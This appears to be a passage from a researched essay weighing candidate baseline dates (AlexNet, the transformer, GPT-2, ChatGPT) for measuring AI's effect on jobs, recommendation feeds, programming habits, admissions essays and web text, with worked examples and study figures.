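For work, the main study of this period is *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022). They used nearly all the job advertisements posted online in the United States from 2010 to 2018, and counted an AI job as one that asked for skills such as machine learning or image recognition. They left out technology companies and business services, which sell AI, to focus on employers that might use it.

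Adopting AI is a choice, and a growing company may be more likely to make it. To reduce this problem, the researchers measured how suitable each workplace was for AI before most of the adoption took place:

workplace exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the workplace's 2010–12 advertisements × the occupation's AI score)

The study used three scores for occupational exposure. The first is based on how relevant AI's areas of progress, such as image recognition, are to the abilities an occupation needs. The second measures the overlap between AI patents and job descriptions. The third rates how suitable tasks are for machine learning, including some that machine learning could not yet do.

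On the first score, workplaces with exposure one standard deviation higher, about the gap between finance and mining, had roughly 16% more growth in advertisements for AI jobs and about 14% less growth in advertisements for all other jobs. The second figure falls to about 5% in comparisons between workplaces of the same company. More exposed workplaces also dropped more of their old skill requirements and added more new ones, although the difference in new skills disappears within companies.

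These results depend on the measure of exposure. Results using the patent score are similar but less stable, and those using the suitability score show no consistent fall in hiring. Job advertisements also measure hiring rather than employment. When the researchers converted the hiring results into employment, they estimated about 7% fewer non-AI jobs by 2018 for each standard deviation of exposure, but the margin of error includes no change.

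Acemoglu and colleagues could not detect any effect of AI on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries. They conclude that AI was still too small relative to the American labour market to have a detectable effect. Their method compares more exposed workplaces with less exposed ones, so the workplace results don't imply that total hiring fell. Workplaces that posted more AI jobs also tended to increase their other hiring, probably because expanding businesses invest in AI.

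The timing only loosely matches the spread of deep learning. AI job advertisements were already rising in 2010 and accelerated around 2015, and most of the fall in non-AI hiring came between 2014 and 2018. Starting in 2012 therefore includes about three years in which little changed. The list of AI skills also covers older methods that compete with deep learning, such as support vector machines, so some of the increase may be unrelated to AlexNet.

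Hiring is a proxy for human influence here, but a poor one for recommendation systems, because they can change what a billion people watch without replacing any workers. Including the sector that YouTube and Facebook belong to, which the study excludes, would therefore not have helped much.

### Phones, social media and older ranking systems

Any comparison of life before and after 2012 also has to account for the spread of smartphones. The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults owned one in 2011 and 77% in late 2016. Facebook announced that it had reached one billion monthly users in October 2012, the same month as AlexNet's win. A change in what people read or believe over these years could come from better ranking of online content, from carrying a smartphone everywhere, or from having friends and relatives online.

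Another invented example shows why these are hard to separate. Suppose a viewer watches 20 minutes of video a day in 2012 and finds 40% of it through recommendations, which is 8 minutes. By 2018 she watches for an hour a day and finds 50% of it that way, which is 30 minutes. If the share had stayed at 40%, she would have found 24 minutes through recommendations. So 16 of the extra 22 minutes come from watching more and 6 from relying more on recommendations. But good recommendations may be why she watches for an hour, and the series can't show how much of the increase is due to them and how much to a new phone.

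The other difficulty is that older ranking systems already did much of what deep learning does. YouTube's previous recommender used matrix factorisation, which also represents viewers and videos as lists of numbers but without the extra layers. When Covington and colleagues tested their candidate network with no hidden layers, it performed much like the old system. Adding layers made its predictions more accurate, which improved a method YouTube was already using. But accuracy at predicting what people will watch does not measure how far the system changes their choices.

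The goal of maximising viewing time also predates the deep networks. In August 2012, two months before the contest, YouTube was explaining to video makers why it focused on watch time. Netflix's subscribers also relied heavily on recommendations by then.

In January 2012, nine months before AlexNet, Facebook spent a week hiding some emotional posts from the feeds of about 689,000 users. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, and the same was true of negative posts and words. The differences were tiny, and word counts are a crude measure of mood. But Facebook had changed what people wrote by changing what they saw, using software that only looked for words on a list.

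## 2017: the transformer

Between 2012 and 2017, companies used different kinds of deep network to recognise images, recommend videos and translate text. Google Translate, for example, used a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time. In June 2017, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*, which proposed a new design for translation called the transformer. Engineers later adapted it to image recognition and video recommendation as well.

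### How attention works

A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the sentence and updates it at every word. By the end of a long sentence, information about the first word has passed through dozens of updates and may have faded. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks so that the networks could draw directly on particular earlier words. The transformer drops the running summary and relies on attention to connect the words.

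For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query by the key of every word in the sentence, which gives one score per pair. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to take a weighted average of the values. For all the words at once, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

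Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, d is the length of each key, and softmax converts scores into shares. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so large that the network learns very slowly.

In the sentence "The driver parked the bus because it was late", "it" might score 2 with "bus", 1 with "driver" and 0 with "late". If we ignore the other words, these scores become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%, so the updated numbers for "it" come mostly from "bus". The network learns from examples how to compute the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes a rule about pronouns. Attention alone ignores word order, so the transformer also adds numbers that mark each word's position.

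The transformer trains faster than a recurrent network because more of its calculations can run at the same time. A recurrent network needs 30 steps in a row for a 30-word sentence, since each step requires the result of the one before. A transformer layer can compare all 900 pairs of words at once, which suits graphics chips. It also connects the first and last words directly, which makes long-range relationships easier to learn. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length of the input, so a history of 10,000 videos would need 100 million.

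Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on standard translation tasks using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The transformer scored 28.4 from English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier result, and 41.8 from English to French after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. Training the German model took about an eighth of the computation used to train a combination of Google's earlier models, which had scored 26.3. The architecture may not explain the whole gain. In 2018, a recurrent network to which researchers had added several newer modelling and training techniques beat the transformer on both language pairs.

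### Shopping, search and translation

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Sequence Transformer for E-commerce Recommendation in Alibaba*, described an early large-scale use of the transformer: ranking products for hundreds of millions of people a day on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. Their model treated the products a shopper had clicked on like words in a sentence. In a live test, it raised the click rate by 7.57% over an older deep-learning model. But a model that used a simpler form of attention and ignored the order of the clicks raised it by 4.55%, so more than half of the improvement didn't require a transformer.

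A few months later, on 25 October 2019, Google announced in *Understanding searches better than ever before* that its search engine would use BERT, a transformer it had released the year before, for one in ten English-language searches in the United States. One of its examples was the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The older system had not accounted for the importance of "to" and returned results for Americans going to Brazil. By October 2020, Google was using BERT for almost every query in English.

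This looks more like a gain in control than a loss for people searching, because they could ask in ordinary sentences and were more likely to find what they meant. BERT also helped select the extracts that Google displays as direct answers, which gave Google's software more influence over which source people read.

In *Recent Advances in Google Translate*, Caswell and Liang (2020) explain that Google Translate used a transformer to process the original sentence but kept a recurrent network to write the translation, because the recurrent network was much faster at this and about as good. This design, better training data and other changes together raised BLEU scores by an average of 5 points across more than 100 languages.

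### Which social feeds use transformers

Feeds matter more for human influence because people see what a feed shows without first asking a question. The blogger jstpst (2026) claims in *Our culture is AI generated at this point* that every major social media feed now uses transformers to decide what to show. Published papers and code support this for several platforms, but not all.

Pinterest's engineers reported in *TransAct* (2023) that a transformer processing users' latest actions helped rank the home feed, and that they also used it for related pins, search and notifications. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a new YouTube recommender built from a language model. The older model used for comparison, which contributed to most of the recommendations people saw, was already a transformer. X published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land's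 *X's algorithm source code drops*, the feed uses a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Meta's papers are less specific. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and Mayuranath, 2026) reports a transformer that improves the choice of advertisements on Facebook's Feed and Reels, but leaves open how Facebook chooses the posts around them. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer-style recommender that serves billions of Meta's users every day, but doesn't name the app.

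It is doubtful that TikTok's recommender is a transformer. The closest evidence comes from Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese version of the app. In *RankMixer*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) found self-attention, which compares every item with every other, "suboptimal" for recommendation. The ranking model they introduced for all of Douyin's traffic replaces it with a fixed reshuffling of numbers. In *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*, Guan, Yang and colleagues (2025) added a component that compares each candidate video with up to 10,000 items in the user's history, but doesn't compare those items with each other. At that length, this takes 10,000 comparisons per candidate instead of 100 million. Whether the result still counts as a transformer depends on the definition, and jstpst asks readers not to quibble about it.

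Other companies were slow to switch. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing an older type of deep network with a transformer on a feed for 1.2 billion members. When Tencent's researchers tested a new ranking model for *TGR* (2026), one of the company's video recommenders still used an older design, while four other services already had transformer-style models. The blogger also lists Bluesky, Spotify and Netflix, but doesn't identify supporting publications. So "every major feed" is too strong, although by 2026 transformers or close relatives were choosing content for billions of people.

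The switch can also change how much control people have over a feed's rules. LinkedIn's transformer needed about 80% fewer input features than its predecessor, so engineers specified less of what the system should consider. Such a system may also be harder for outsiders to check. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann notes that earlier versions of X's code revealed a preference for Musk's posts. In the new version, a trained model controls the selection, so a similar preference could be hidden in its weights and not appear in the code.

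### One architecture for choosing and writing

The best argument for starting in 2017 is that the transformer now underlies both feeds and chatbots. Culture depends on what people make and on what other people get to see. A start date based on a text generator emphasises what people make, and one based on recommenders emphasises what others see, whereas the transformer is connected to both.

YouTube built part of its recommendation system from a language model. Ruining He and colleagues started with a model from Google's Gemini family, which had learned to predict the next piece of text. They gave each video a short code based on its content and on which videos people tended to watch together, and added these codes to the model's vocabulary. Then they trained it further on a mixture of viewing histories and video descriptions. At this stage, the model could predict the next video in a history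 and still write ordinary text. Finally, they trained it specifically to recommend videos, giving more weight to clicks that led to satisfying viewing. YouTube now uses it to find candidate videos, which other models rank.

Some recommenders trained from scratch work in a similar way. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) explains that a recommender can both find an item and predict a user's response to it by predicting the next item in a sequence. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, used one generative model in place of a chain of separate systems. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic in its two main feeds, the model matched the whole chain's performance, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025).

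A hypothetical example shows why it could be useful to measure both who makes content and who chooses it. Suppose someone finds for herself 30% of the videos she watches, and a feed recommends the rest. If people made 90% of the videos in each group, people both made and chose only 27% of what she watches. An indicator that tracked only AI-generated content would put human influence at 90%.

However, an analyst could calculate that 27% from any start date. Choosing 2017 adds the idea of a common cause, but a shared architecture doesn't guarantee similar effects. jstpst writes that scrolling through a feed is "the same thing" as spending all day talking to ChatGPT, but YouTube's model chooses among existing videos rather than making new ones. A video maker who loses viewers to a change in ranking still decides what to film, but that decision may also disappear if a generator makes the video.

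### A date with almost no exposure

In 2017, hardly anyone outside machine learning had contact with a transformer. The table gives the dates by which companies had reported using one, although some systems may have used one earlier.

| Service | In use by | Time since June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao product ranking | May 2019 | almost 2 years |
| Google Search | October 2019 | over 2 years |
| Google Translate | June 2020 | 3 years |
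| Pinterest home feed | June 2023 | 6 years |
| YouTube recommender built from Gemini | October 2025 | over 8 years |
| LinkedIn feed | February 2026 | over 8 years |

A measure that starts in 2017 therefore begins with about two years in which transformers could have had very little effect on the public, so any change in an indicator during that time almost certainly had another cause.

A 2017 start also puts the deep-learning systems of the previous five years into the baseline, which can leave out large changes. Caswell and Liang write that the 5-point improvement in translation by 2020 was comparable to the one from the switch to a neural network in 2016. A 2017 start counts only the later improvement as change. The baseline also includes the large share of viewing that YouTube's recommendations already accounted for.

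Live tests suggest that replacing an older recommender with a transformer often adds only a little to the time people spend on a service. LinkedIn's new system increased time spent on its feed by 2.10%. On Douyin, Zhu and colleagues increased time in the app by 1.08% with a ranking model without self-attention. Gains of this size matter to companies, but are far too small to account for the influence feeds already had.

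Time spent is a poor proxy for influence, because a new system could change whose work people see without changing how long they watch. He and colleagues counted how many different videos made up 95% of the recommendations people saw from each system. The new system's count was 2.6 times the old one's for long videos and 13 times for short ones. This could spread attention across more video makers. But both systems were transformers, so the 2017 design can't explain the difference.

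A more fundamental problem with starting in 2017 is that the date marks an engineering choice. A measure that counted only transformers as AI exposure would include LinkedIn's feed but might exclude Douyin's, even though both learn from people's past behaviour and select what they see next. How a feed compares items in a user's history does not change how much control the user has over it.

### When 2017 and 2019 would give different answers

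GPT-2 is a transformer, but when it was released in February 2019, none of the services in the table had reported using one. An indicator that responds only to transformers should therefore have about the same baseline in June 2017 as in February 2019. Kulveit and colleagues propose one indicator, the share of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI, for which this is probably true, because text generators were not yet in wide public use on either date.

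The exact date in 2019 matters more for search. Google used BERT for no American English queries in 2017, about 10% in late 2019 and close to 100% a year later. Moving the start date from 2017 to the end of 2019 therefore reduces the measured rise from nearly 100 percentage points to about 90. These figures measure how widely Google used BERT, not whether people lost influence.

Larger differences are likely in indicators that were already changing for other reasons. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and media. That decision by Facebook's managers could make the change in the share of news in people's feeds look quite different when measured from 2017 than from 2019.

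The choice of start date also affects measures of hiring. Most of the fall in non-AI job advertisements that Acemoglu and colleagues found came between 2014 and 2018. Starting in 2017 would include the end of that fall, while starting in 2019 would put all of it in the baseline. The difference would reflect older AI systems that employers were already adopting, because transformers were barely used outside research at the time.

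## 2019: GPT-2 and the language models before ChatGPT

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue almost any passage a person typed in. It was a transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues had developed for translation.

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The researchers chose pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three points from other users, as a rough sign of quality. To write, the model gives each possible next word a probability, a program picks one of the likelier words at random, and the process repeats with that word added. The probability of a whole passage is then

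P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A GPT-2 user supplied the opening words and could discard the result, but didn't choose any of the words the model generated. About half of GPT-2's samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but it did worse on technical ones. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

In February, OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, about 8% of the full size, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It called this an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped the delay would give them time to discuss the risks. The next day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, summarised the complaints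 of many academic language researchers, who said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity.

The plan to release larger and larger versions came only in May, MIT Technology Review reported. OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights that month and one with 774 million in August. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied the full model. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. But a person had first picked out some of the better GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist would.

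The technology site Synced (2019) dates the release of the full model to 5 November. By then OpenAI had less reason to withhold it. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, and more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it admitted it could not know of every case.

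2019 is a good baseline for tracking the share of new text that people write, because that share must have been close to 100%. Measuring the later decline is harder. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's output. Suppose machines write 100 of 10,000 new articles, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the articles that people wrote. It would flag 95 machine articles and 495 human ones, so an auditor would put the machine share at almost 6% instead of 1%. Running the same detector on articles from before 2019 would reveal most of this error, since any article it flagged would almost certainly be a false alarm.

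### From downloads to Copilot

At first, people had to download GPT-2 and run the code to use it. In May 2019 a programmer, Adam King, put it on a website where anyone could try it, and by July a company had used it to build a tool that completed lines of code. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that originally ran on GPT-2, had more than a million players by mid-2020.

In 2020, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. It didn't publish the weights, so developers sent text to the company's computers through a programming interface and received the model's continuation. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, used a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code.

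| Date | New access | Open to | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–November 2019 | GPT-2, in stages | anyone able to run it | no count |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 interface | developers OpenAI had approved | tens of thousands of developers by March 2021 |
| June 2021 | Copilot preview | programmers on a waiting list | over 1.2 million in the first year |
| November 2021 | GPT-3 interface without a waiting list | developers in supported countries | no separate count |
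| June 2022 | Copilot general release | any programmer, mostly for $10 a month | about 400,000 subscribers after a month |

These company figures measure different things. OpenAI said in March 2021 that more than 300 applications used GPT-3 and that it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Some people were therefore reading GPT-3's output in other companies' products without knowing it, but nobody recorded how many people read it or what they did as a result.

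Programmers had much closer contact with language models, though the 1.2 million people who tried the Copilot preview were equivalent to only about 1.4% of GitHub's 83 million users. Copilot suggests the next few lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts, edits or ignores them. In an experiment by Sida Peng and colleagues, programmers with Copilot finished a set task 55.8% faster than those without it. GitHub said in June 2022 that, in files where programmers had switched it on, Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python. That figure measures how much these programmers used Copilot, but not whether they lost any control over what they built.

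### METR's time horizon

The year 2019 is a natural start date for measuring what AI can do. AlexNet could only label photographs and the first transformer could only translate, so neither can be measured on the same general scale as today's models. GPT-2 could attempt many kinds of task without special training. On one test of common-sense reasoning, it answered 70.7% of questions correctly. The previous record was 63.7%, and people scored more than 92%.

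The best-known scale comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form:

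chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish faster than people.

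*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives GPT-2 a time horizon of 2 seconds. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled more than 14 times in seven years.

The choice of start date also changes this trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days, roughly the often-quoted seven months, for models released since 2019. The estimate falls to 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These doubling times mean growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. Starting with GPT-2 therefore gives the longest record and the slowest growth. The early part of the record is also the weakest, because METR added new tasks in 2026 but did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on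 them.

The general trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour two years later, so some of the faster growth since 2023 may have come from passing through this easier range.

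The latest models are nearly too capable for the test to measure. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse where the work calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

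### Why capability cannot date a loss of influence

A start date based on METR's time horizons would not account for YouTube's recommendation networks. These networks can't write a program or fix a bug and would fail every METR task, but by 2018 they selected most of what people watched on the site.

The horizon can also grow before models take over many decisions, because a model can't take over a decision until somebody gives it access. The horizon grew about a hundredfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but for most of those four years few people outside programming used a language model at work. The full GPT-2 also belongs on METR's chart from February 2019, nine months before the public could download it.

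Even today, the tasks people can hand over to AI are much shorter than the benchmark suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the tasks AI completed inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. Part of the reason, according to METR, is that its tasks are mostly in software, come with clear instructions and have answers that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge that a newcomer lacks.

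The curve also has no obvious start date. A quantity that keeps doubling looks much the same from any point, and the curve starts in 2019 only because the earliest model METR could test dates from then. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, describe ChatGPT's launch as a jump in public awareness and adoption, not in the growth of capability. They add that employers also hire according to what they expect AI to do later, so a job could disappear before any model can do it. To date a loss of influence, an analyst needs to know when people gained access to a model, what they used it for, and whether they could still overrule it.

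### Codeforces before and after Copilot

Programmers are the best group in which to look for effects before ChatGPT, because they had a widely used AI tool 17 months earlier. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site records every solution a user submits but not whether AI helped write it.

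Yao therefore looked for changes in behavior that AI help would plausibly cause. People working alone typically submit a solution, fix it if it is wrong, and try again. Someone who pastes in a generated solution is more likely to succeed at once, and may find it harder to repair code they didn't write. The pattern consistent with AI help is therefore more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer retries within half an hour of a failure.

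The study groups users by the date of their first rated contest. Those who entered in 2015–18 learned before AI tools arrived, so they are the comparison group. The 2019–21 entrants started before Copilot's preview on 29 June 2021, and the 2021–24 entrants started after it. Each figure in the table is a group's change after the anchor date minus the change among the 2015–18 entrants over the same period.

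| Practice habit | 2019–21 entrants, Copilot anchor | 2019–21 entrants, ChatGPT anchor | 2021–24 entrants, ChatGPT anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at first attempt | +4.0 points | +1.4 points | +5.9 points |
| Attempts per solved problem | −0.18 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| Quick retries | −1.0 point | +0.9 points | −1.9 points |

The Copilot test stops in September 2022, so ChatGPT cannot have caused the changes in its column. All three changes are in the direction expected from AI help. With ChatGPT as the start date, the rise in first-attempt successes among the same users is only about a third as large, and their quick retries move opposite to the expected direction. Yao attributes the smaller rise to the baseline, which runs until September 2022 and so already includes more than a year of changed habits.

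As a simplified example, suppose a user solves 40% of problems at the first attempt before Copilot's launch and 44% from then on. If half of her baseline period falls after that launch, her baseline is 42%, and a study that uses ChatGPT's release as its start date finds a rise of 2 points instead of 4.

This does not prove that Copilot changed anyone's habits, and Yao cautions that the shift does not closely match the release of either Copilot or ChatGPT. Neither group of newer users shows a jump in the quarterly data at either launch, and the trend among the 2019–21 entrants already differed from that of the older users before then. When Yao compared people at the same stage of their contest careers, the 2019–21 and 2021–24 entrants solved almost the same share of problems at the first attempt, although one group had started before either tool existed. The gap between the 2021–24 entrants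 and the oldest users was also largest on fairly hard problems and absent on the easiest, where AI should have helped most.

Established users did not move towards the pattern when ChatGPT came out and, if anything, moved slightly away from it. The change therefore came mainly from newer users, who may have learned with AI, picked up different habits from each other, or become more experienced. Skill alone is an unlikely explanation. Before ChatGPT, higher-rated users showed less of the pattern, and a typical user would have needed to gain about 1,350 rating points to match the rise in first-attempt successes among the 2021–24 entrants.

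A ChatGPT baseline for these programmers certainly includes a trend that began before ChatGPT. AI contaminates the baseline only if it caused part of that trend, which Yao considers the leading explanation but could not verify.

Yao also examines whether people who practise this way become worse programmers. Among users with no link to two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed the pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release gained fewer points in their Codeforces ratings. A difference of one standard deviation in the pattern's strength was associated with gaining about 18 fewer points, or 6% of the average gain. Users who had reached the finals of the elite contests showed no clear difference, but more of them had stopped practising, and Yao warns that this could explain nearly all of the contrast between the groups.

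In the university finals, one of those contests, 2021–24 entrants whose habits had shifted more were on teams that solved slightly more problems, about 0.16 more on an average of 4.8. Yao interprets this to mean that the qualifying rounds weed out people who let AI do their practice for them and keep those who use it to learn. The result is statistically fragile and disappears under the strictest test. Still, these contests measure what people can do without AI. Oberman's index of disempowerment requires such a measure, and few other data provide one. Loss of skill is only a proxy for disempowerment, since a programmer who can't work unaided may still decide what to build.

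### Programmers, everyone else and the pandemic

A 2019 start date works well for studying programmers because it leaves more than two years before Copilot's preview in June 2021. That is long enough to show how their habits were already changing, and it keeps Copilot's effects out of the baseline. June 2021 would mark programmers' first wide exposure more exactly, but an analyst who chose it would still need the earlier data to estimate the pre-trend.

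Moving the start date from 2022 back to 2019 adds almost four years in which most other people made little direct use of language models. Frank and colleagues doubt that Copilot spread from programming into office administration, architecture or law. If the number of secretaries fell between 2019 and late 2022, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are very unlikely to have caused it, so their release dates can serve as placebo dates. The fall might still reflect older kinds of automation, or the improvements companies were making to search and recommendation in the same years.

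A change measured from 2019 might also reflect COVID-19. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020, four months after the full release of GPT-2, and American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February to almost 15% in April. The shock also affected occupations unevenly. Frank and colleagues found that workers in occupations exposed to language models were normally 20% to 80% less likely to be claiming unemployment benefits than workers in unexposed ones. This gap widened in 2020 and 2021, probably because people in exposed jobs could more often work from home. Comparing 2019 with 2021 would therefore make exposure to AI appear to protect workers from unemployment.

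The advantage of 2019 as a baseline is that it was the last full year before the pandemic. But any change measured from 2019 to the present includes the pandemic's lasting effects, such as remote work, and dropping the data for 2020 and 2021 doesn't remove them. Statistical controls for each quarter, like those in the Codeforces study, remove only what affected everyone equally. More than half of the period when the 2019–21 entrants joined their first rated contests came after the pandemic began. School and university closures may have changed how these newcomers learned to program, before any of them could try Copilot.

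## November 2022: the release of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, on a free website. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that the company had trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Programmers already had Copilot, but most people had never used a language model, and ChatGPT let them use one without writing code.

Bove (2023) reported in *Fortune* that ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time (Reuters, *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, 2023).

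OpenAI's own counts are of weekly users, and in February 2026 it announced 900 million, Search Engine Land reported. At the end of July, three years and eight months after the release, AFP reported that the company said it had more than 1 billion (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). AFP compares this with six years for Facebook, which is right if counted from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, rather than from its launch in 2004. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an interview in which OpenAI's Adam Fry put the figure at 1.2 billion. In early December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed a Bloomberg report that more than 100 million of these weekly users were paying.

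Fry also said that people now send ChatGPT about one search-like query for every five they send Google. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two.

These numbers explain why researchers usually choose this date, but they also show a weakness. ChatGPT's users grew from a hundred million people, little more than 1% of the world's population, to 1.2 billion, about one person in seven. Exposure was still rising four years after the release. A study that compares 2022 with 2023 therefore measures the effects of a product that most people had not yet tried.

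### An exact day

With ChatGPT, unlike AlexNet or the transformer, the announcement and the first public access came on the same day.

In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from six yearly cycles. The 2022 deadline was 1 December, one day after ChatGPT's release, so few of that year's applicants, if any, could have used it. This gave the researchers three cycles before ChatGPT and three after. Counting everything from December 2022 as "after" would have put the 2022 cycle in the wrong group.

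A commercial detector, GPTZero, flagged almost no essays in the first three cycles. By 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one essay that the detector classed as mainly AI-written, although all of them had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

Writing is a proxy for influence here, and it is unclear whether these applicants lost any influence. The essays improved most in grammar, style and clarity, which may have helped people who write English as a second language to make their own case. But an essay written mostly by AI is weaker evidence of what the applicant thinks and can do. Admissions officers still made the decisions. After accounting for about 400 other characteristics, Isley and colleagues estimated that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by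 1.5 percentage points. The office did not use detection software, but in an experiment its staff could often recognise AI writing, and they gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written.

### How much of the web AI writes

November 2022 works best as a start date for measuring text on the web. Archives hold billions of pages from before the release, and researchers can run the same AI-text detector on old and new pages.

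Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), uses Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of publicly accessible web pages about once a month. The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all. A detector called Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the researchers counted pages scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI writing or editing.

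The detector flagged 1.07% of pages on .com addresses in the second half of 2022 and 9.35% in the first half of 2026. It still flagged only about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov addresses, though the .gov sample was so small that its 0.76% came from just five flagged pages.

The 1% from before the release is best read as the detector's own error. The share of pages that a detector flags is

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

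Here p is the true share of AI pages, s is the share of those pages that the detector catches, and f is the share of human pages that it flags by mistake. When p is close to zero, as it is for old pages, the flagged share is close to f. Running the detector on old pages therefore measures f directly, as with the GPT-2 detector.

Two pieces of evidence support this reading. Pangram's more accurate commercial detector flagged very few pages in the early snapshots. The .com share also stayed between 1.04% and 1.09% in all four half-years of 2021 and 2022. If it had reflected actual AI text, it should have risen as more developers gained access to GPT-3. Some of the flagged pages may still have been AI-written, since some GPT-3 output probably reached the web.

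AI text on .com pages rose by a little over 8 percentage points. That figure is safer than the ratio, which is almost ninefold if the initial 1% is accurate. If the 1% is all error, AI text grew from practically nothing and the ratio means very little.

### Why 10% and 35% are both right

In the July 2026 sample from Pew's study, the detector flagged 10% of all pages, but 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

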